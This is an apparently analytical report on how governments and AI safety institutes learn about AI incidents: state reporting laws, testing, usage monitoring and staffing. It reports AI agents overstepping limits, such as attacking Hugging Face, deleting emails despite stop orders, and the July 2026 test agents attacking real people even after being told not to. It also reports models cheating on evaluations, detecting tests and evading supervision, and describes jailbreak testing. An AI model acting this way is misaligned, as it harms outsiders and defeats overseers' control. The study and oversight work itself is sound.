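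Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all the categories except deception require actual harm. Only the deception category can therefore give California a warning before anyone is hurt. They also argue that reports about mass casualties would tell governments little they did not already know. This goes slightly too far, since officials can know about a disaster without knowing, until they receive a report, that a model was involved.

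That category is also the hardest to apply. The developer has to decide whether the model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can answer these questions without the information a report is supposed to produce. In August 2026 a California official said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had not met the reporting threshold.

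### Who receives the reports, and what is in them

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours, but can do so to any appropriate authority, such as the local police.

The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. SB 53 does not require the developer to supply logs or explain the root cause, and it gives Cal OES no power to demand more detail. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must eventually send a final report.

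Members of the public, like developers, can report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. This could help when a victim notices something the developer has missed. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. An outsider may also struggle to explain why an incident qualifies, since most of the evidence about a model's behaviour is on its developer's servers.

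Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries may be more informative than the other reports Cal OES receives. They can cover a model that the company has never released, and they are required even if nothing has gone wrong.

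California's SB 53 sets no standard for how thorough the underlying risk assessments must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting rule without minimum standards gives companies a reason to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against this. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it can face a penalty for not following that framework. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can promise relatively little.

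CAISI does not automatically receive any of this information. Cal OES or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the Legislature or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security. California could therefore send CAISI a copy, but CAISI has no right to one. The provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. It does not mention foreign governments either, so UK AISI and the EU's AI Office would probably have to get the information from the developer or the US federal government.

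The public will see even less, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that Cal OES may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company's identity secret. For example, if it reviewed only one incident in a year, naming the month and the type of product might identify the developer.

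Employees can also report to the state. A frontier developer may not punish staff who handle these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. An employee could therefore alert the state to an event that the company had decided was not reportable. The attorney general can pass on employees' reports as well, but must not publish names in the annual summary of them.

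### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws cover the same four categories of incident as California's and use its thresholds for computing power and revenue, but they require developers to report sooner.

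The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Both keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

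Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that one of its agents has been falsifying its activity records to avoid supervision, and suppose this meets the deception test. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January, but it has until 19 January to tell California. The gap could be wider in practice, because California's period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, and a company might argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. The words "reasonable belief" in the New York and Illinois laws make that argument harder there.

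New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. This office has more freedom than Cal OES. It can send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which clearly allows it to inform CAISI and might allow it to inform a foreign institute. It can also write regulations, and the Act suggests that it consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore get much fuller reports than California without passing another law.

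The New York law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer that tested an unreleased model only in California and Texas could argue that it did not have to report to New York. To deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and three contacts for official enquiries, and pay a share of the office's costs.

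Illinois requires developers to send reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Like California's law, the Illinois law lets these offices share incident reports but does not mention sharing the summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because the federal government is usually better placed than a state agency to judge a threat to national security.

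From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The audit covers the part of the Act on safety frameworks and public disclosures, not the part that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor may still notice an unreported incident, since the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's findings.

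In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers. New York's first yearly summary of incidents is due from January 2028, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. An incident in the first days after Illinois's law takes effect might not appear in an official summary for almost two years.

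### Attempts to strengthen or override the state laws

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026) still included better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on. The paper regards SB 53 as a first step whose main value is the evidence it can generate for later policy. The law's narrow definition of an incident is therefore a weakness, because it limits that evidence.

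The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order put states at risk of losing federal broadband money if they did not comply, as Government Technology reported when New York's governor signed the first version of RAISE. The order also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed SB 315 seven months later. An act of Congress could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

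Each state law also lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, once the state has recognised the federal rule as at least equally strict. If the federal government created such a rule and sent the reports to CAISI, the institute would gain a regular source of information that it now lacks. California might then stop receiving reports from developers that chose the federal rule, but New York requires those developers to send it copies at the same time.

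### Are developers complying?

The first public accusation under SB 53 was that a company had failed to follow its own safety framework, rather than that it had failed to report an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

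OpenAI denied this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that had both high cyber risk and the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working independently.

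OpenAI's explanation may be right about what it intended. But it clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model, and an outsider who read the framework before then could reasonably have expected the safeguards. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project made a second allegation in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control.

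In both cases the Midas Project could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published. It could not have checked in the same way whether a developer had failed to report an incident, because the reports and most of the evidence are confidential.

No public figure exists for how many incident reports Cal OES has received. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said that when SB 53 passed, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious enough to report had happened, that developers had missed an incident, or that they had decided the definition did not apply.

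### South Korea, China and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to the American state laws, and its safety duties start at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Article 32 requires developers above that threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. These submissions could show the ministry how a company handles incidents, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

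A separate Korean law on information networks has such a deadline. Online service providers must report a hacking incident to the science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency within 24 hours of learning about it. A Korean chatbot company would have to report a break-in to its own servers. If someone used the chatbot to break into a shop's website, the shop, not the chatbot company, would have to report it, and the shop would probably not know that the attacker had used AI.

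China's duty is broader in that it does not depend on injury or a minimum loss. Under Article 14 of its 2023 rules for generative AI, a company that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. It must also report illegal content that it finds. The article does not say how many days the company has to report. A Chinese developer that caught a fraudster writing fake messages from a bank would have to tell the government, while an American developer could close the account without having to tell anyone under the three state laws.

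This rule gives officials information about ordinary misuse that Western institutes mostly lack, but it also exposes users to serious harm. Illegal content in China includes political speech that the government bans, so a company may have to report dissidents as well as fraudsters. The duty covers only services offered to the public in mainland China.

China also has rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025. They apply to network operators in general, including AI companies that run online services. Most operators must report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than California's 15 days, but the rules cover damage to networks and data, so a model that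 deceived its developer without causing such damage would not normally trigger them.

Japan's 2025 AI law does not require incident reporting, but the country's personal information law requires companies to report certain data breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission, including those that affect more than 1,000 people. The commission expects a first report within about three to five days and a full one within 30 days, or 60 if the breach was probably malicious. An AI company that leaked its users' conversations might have to report the leak under this law, but it would not have to report that a user had obtained instructions for making a weapon.

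### The reporting rules compared

The table leaves out the American 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which is the same in all three states.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES | Anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2028 |
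| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary by 1 January 2029 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No single event; developers submit the results of their safety work | None for individual incidents | Science minister | None specified |
| South Korea, network law | Hacking of an online service | 24 hours | Science ministry or Korea Internet & Security Agency | None specified |
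| China, generative AI rules | Illegal content or illegal use that the company finds | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities | None specified |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | A "relatively major" or worse network incident | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace authority for most operators | None specified |
| Japan, AI law | No duty to report | None | None | None |
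| Japan, personal information law | Certain breaches of personal data | About 3 to 5 days, then a full report within 30 or 60 days | Personal Information Protection Commission | None specified |

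## What can an institute find out without the developer's data?

Under the reporting laws, governments learn only about events that developers notice and decide to report. An institute can also collect its own evidence by testing any model it can buy or download, tracking the software that people connect to AI agents, reading users' public posts, and surveying users about their habits. These methods can reveal a weakness or a new kind of harm, but they are much worse at showing how common it is, because the developer usually has the only full count of a model's use.

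### Testing a model that is already on sale

UK AISI tests leading models "before and after deployment", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). To test safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer forbids. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up its first two years of testing, measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The staff found one in every system they tested. For one model, this took 10 minutes with a publicly known trick. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

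Those times are for biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily. Safeguards on other subjects were often much easier to get past, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. In one comparison, general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. An institute therefore can't assume that a new version is safer than the last.

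Repeating tests on new models can show whether they behave worse than earlier ones. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people will install. Officials could ask OpenAI about the increase without having seen any customer's records.

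Scores can also change because testers have improved their methods. UK AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools around one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 the institute showed that results depend on how much computing power a test allows, and it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. To compare two versions fairly, testers have to run both under the same conditions and check how each got its answers. They can't do this if the developer has withdrawn the older version.

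UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were hiding their abilities. It found none, although in a few cases a model recognized that it was being tested and acted differently. The search looked for written statements of intent to underperform, so it could have missed a model that underperformed on purpose without writing this down.

### How much a clean result proves

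Suppose an institute makes 3,000 attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent from a released model, and the model refuses every time. If the safeguards failed on average once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of the model refusing all 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore just enough to rule out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

Under the statistical "rule of three", if n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, so a million similar attempts by users could produce about 1,000 failures. The real number might also be zero, and the institute cannot tell from this test which figure is closer. To lower the upper limit to one failure per million attempts, the institute would need about three million attempts without a failure.

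The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will try. Testers learn much less from rewording one question 3,000 times than from trying 3,000 different attacks. Real attackers also copy each other, so a method that works once may soon work for hundreds of people.

Small numbers also make it hard to judge an update. Suppose the updated model fails three times in another 3,000 attempts. If the safeguards were equally strong both times, three failures would all fall in the second batch by chance one time in eight. The institute would need more tests before telling the developer that the update had weakened the safeguards.

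### What deeper access would add

An institute that buys ordinary access sees what a customer sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product's filters can hide what the model could do without them. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent testers from getting statistically reliable results. The paper distinguishes three deeper kinds of access.

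| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The same as any customer | A test of the safeguards that users actually face |
| Black-box | Answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning, possibly from a version without refusals or filters | A way to separate the model's abilities from the strength of its safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | More precise measurements from the same number of tests |
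| White-box | All the model's internals, and the ability to train it further | A search for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |

Internal documents would also help an institute decide what to test, because they can describe the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. If they showed that the developer had tested a filter only in English, for example, the institute would know to try other languages. What an institute can find also depends on how much time it has. UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations last more than 20 working days.

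The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might call for grey-box access and substantial information. They would reserve white-box access for the biggest changes, or for cases where the release decision depends on the results. Deeper access increases the risk that a developer's secrets will leak, but evaluators could work through a controlled interface that lets them analyse the model without holding its weights.

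Even white-box access would not show what people have done with a model, because its weights contain no log of their requests.

### Open-weight models

An institute can get white-box access to an open-weight model without asking anyone. It downloads the weights and tests the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot watch the tests or change the model. This lets CAISI examine Chinese models whose developers have no agreement with it. For example, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the same month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it.

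CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was completed 22 days after the model's release. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and on cyber tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

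These estimates don't help much in judging what an attacker could achieve with an open-weight model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

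The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the simulated network had no active defence. The test also can't show whether criminals are using the model.

### Tracking the tools that people give to agents

An agent can do only what its tools allow, so the tools that people publish and download offer some evidence of what agents are doing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for UK AISI, covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers, which might let an agent read a calendar or send money.

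The study collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they gather information, analyse it or act on the outside world. Human experts who classified samples of the tools agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

Download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers. Over the 16 months, tools that act on the outside world grew from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. About 90 per cent of server downloads were for software development and other IT work. But the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. UK AISI worked on the monitoring with the Bank of England, which could use such a rise to decide which firms to interview.

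An institute can spot a trend early by tracking public tools. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

However, a download shows only that someone installed a tool, perhaps just to try it. The 1,578 payment servers are evidence that agents could move money, but they do not show how much was moved or whether anyone lost any. The figures also leave out private tools and many of those that run on remote servers. General tools are the hardest to interpret, because an agent can use the same browser tool to book a train or to flood a government website with requests. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed.

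### Reading what users post

UK AISI also funded a study of how agents misbehave in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to be "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer did not intend. The study also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

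Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and they described 698 separate incidents. The researchers checked the stronger model on 52 posts, and its scores matched two experts' joint verdict slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other.

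In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. But 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, and none received a 9.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so general chatter about scheming does not explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, since several companies released new agents during those months, but the study has no count of how many people were using them. If that number had grown sixfold, incidents per user would have fallen.

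X users are also more likely than most people to work in technology, and some screenshots may be fake. It is often hard to tell whether an agent deceived its user or just made a mistake. Even so, the study found failures in everyday work, most of which were missing from the AI Incident Database, a well-known public collection. An institute could run such a search continuously and investigate a sudden jump in reported failures long before a formal report arrived.

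### How incident databases work

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit material, mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service, and a language model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard that could lead to one, or neither. By mid-2026 the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 1,460, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

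The automatic labels can be questionable. In the OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-generated explanation classifies the break-in at Hugging Face as disruption of critical infrastructure. An official applying the EU's definition, which requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible, might well disagree. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

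The same event can also appear more than once. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit months later may create a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, then removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, leaving three individual cases.

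Many other harms never appear in either database, because both depend heavily on the press. They are likely to include a shocking chatbot conversation in the United States, but probably not a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even if that system affects far more people. An institute can use these databases to find cases worth investigating, but a rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

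### Turning a count into a rate

To find out whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, an institute needs to divide the number of harmful events by the number of times harm could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for American chatbot users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The researchers first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's published user numbers and its share of web traffic. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that figure to all chatbots. They used OpenAI's published test results to estimate that about 60 per cent of the answers were inadequate until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that.

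| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an inadequate answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of inadequate answers rose by two-thirds even though the rate fell by almost half, mainly because many more people were using chatbots. A government looking only at the count might wrongly conclude that chatbots were getting worse. The lower rate would still be no reason to stop worrying, because more people were receiving bad answers.

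The figures are rough. OpenAI's tests used difficult conversations, so the true failure rates may have been lower, and other companies' chatbots may have behaved differently. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they estimated only a 59 per cent chance that use had risen while the rate of harm fell.

The calculation also depends on numbers OpenAI chose to publish. Without them, an institute would have had only a handful of news stories and could not have calculated a rate. For cyber-attacks and deepfake scams, the researchers could not establish a trend, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed ones go unreported.

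### Surveys, victims and the police

Surveys can supply some of the missing totals. UK AISI surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British population and found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and that 4 per cent did so daily. In a separate survey of nearly 2,500 voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users said they had asked about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13 per cent of eligible voters.

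The institute followed the election survey with experiments that compared chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Chatbots increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in misinformation about as much as searches did. The survey showed how many people were using chatbots this way, and the experiments gave some idea of how it affected their beliefs.

UK AISI also studied Reddit posts about outages of the companion service Character.AI. When the service went offline one day in June, posts in a community for its users rose to more than 30 times the hourly average. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep during such outages. This is good evidence that some users had become dependent on the service, but it does not show what share of users are dependent, because the people most upset by an outage are also the most likely to post about it.

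Surveys work poorly for crime, because a fraudster is unlikely to admit to using a chatbot. Victims, banks, the police and cyber agencies are better placed to learn about the damage. UK AISI works closely with one such agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is the government's cyber-defence agency. But a case is recorded as AI misuse only if someone recognises and reports the model's part in it. The best evidence may be on the offender's computer, as in the hospital example, but the police first have to identify the offender.

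## Do the institutes have the staff, money and security for the work?

Testing released models and searching for signs of harm take skilled people, computing power and secure places to work. UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, and the AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, but none of the three is likely to examine every new model in depth. Deep testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

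### Staff and money

The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* takes these figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

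The staffing figures do not separate people who test new models from people who follow released ones or handle incidents. If 5 to 15 companies have to follow the systemic-risk rules, as the Code's drafters assumed, the safety unit has between three and eight people for each company. These staff have to read Model Reports and incident reports, evaluate models and prepare cases that may end in court. That may be enough people to question one developer closely about a suspected problem, but it would be far too few to read raw usage data, where false alarms alone could occupy thousands of reviewers.

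UK AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British sum is not a yearly budget, but even spread over ten years, it would give UK AISI nearly five times CAISI's expected 2026 funding each year.

The British institute, AISI, has hired leading technical people although it pays less than private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They would rather it did not become a research funder, for example, but it already funds some outside research through its Alignment Project, which AISI announced in February 2026 had raised £27 million with its partners.

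Institutes can save some effort by sharing tools. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use UK AISI's testing software, Inspect. UK AISI has also released a program that ends a test once the results are precise enough, which saves computing power.

### More models than evaluations

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Those two companies alone introduced at least 14 models and versions that year, though not all were offered to the public. Anthropic's included Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and 5.1, Fable 5 and 5.1, and Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. OpenAI's included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.2 Astra.

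UK AISI published about 40 posts between January and late October. Only four were evaluations of a single named model (Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3), but that count understates its work, because other posts compare several models and many results go privately to developers. The institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. At that pace, the two institutes can probably examine most of the leading American models at least once, on a few subjects.

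Retesting each model after release is harder. UK AISI's longest evaluations take more than 20 working days, so running 14 in a row would take more than a year. The institute can run several at once, but staff have to check each one's results. Testing every later update would multiply the work.

Staff also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network UK AISI had built to test hacking ability. Once models can finish a test, it no longer shows how much better the next model is.

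The institutes can also delay each other. If American agencies review a model first, as the White House reportedly wanted in September, a slow American review holds up the British one, and UK AISI may have to start with the version already released.

UK AISI is taking on more work before models are released. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee them. This is a good reason to examine models during development, but specialists who do so cannot spend that time on models already in use.

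### Would a compulsory review help?

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. So if CAISI received three models at once and could finish only one evaluation in time, the other two could be released before their evaluations were finished.

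OpenAI partly addresses this by calling for a stronger CAISI, which would develop its methods with the companies. Khan notes that the government already has classified intelligence and weapons expertise but lacks access to models, the latest testing methods and enough of the right people. She thinks it could acquire these without letting companies help design their own tests. With only about five frontier developers to cover, a government-run review might also be faster and more independent than the new industry of private assessors OpenAI envisages.

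Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a tougher system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. An understaffed agency with that power would delay models instead of letting them through unexamined, which might give developers a reason to support a larger budget. The power to reverse a release would be more useful for monitoring than the power to delay one. But officials would often need evidence from actual use to know when to reverse a release, and collecting that evidence also takes staff.

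### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two of its simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did both to find out what a capable attacker could achieve with the models.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff found that an agent had gone beyond its task and was acting against real people. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

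Their review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, which had begun on 25 July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to compromise a publicly used software project and deceive the people involved. A project maintainer recognised the danger and stopped the attempt. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

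Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures do not show how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and the models were tested without the filters that are on in the public versions.

The institute identified several causes. The task was difficult, and in some runs faulty instructions made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the test. But agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and it admitted that it had not revisited this decision quickly enough. UK AISI also had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, so its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after three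 days.

UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. By then, it had notified the online platform used by the agents and had contacted other people affected. It also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several of its teams worked on repairs with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. They restricted internet access, added monitoring during tests, and changed how they design tests. By 1 October they could resume most of the work. The pause overlapped with the September launches and the loss of early access to American models. The institute could still use fully simulated tests, including the one it published on GPT-6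 Astra.

After this episode, it is harder to assume that a model is safe with an institute because the institute means well. The filters help protect everyone the model can reach, so a public body that removes them needs security at least as good as a developer's, and the people to maintain it. When that security fails, the institute also loses time it could have spent examining other models.

### What the October follow-up found

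On 23 October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study of why the models had behaved this way. AISI (2026) defines "alignment" as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious case with simulated responses, so that the models could not reach the real internet.

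The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the person under attack was real and had nothing to do with the test. The more they added, the more likely Mythos 5 was to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. They had put that instruction in a summary of the model's earlier work, whereas a user would normally state such limits at the start.

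Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, there was clear evidence of a gap in three models.

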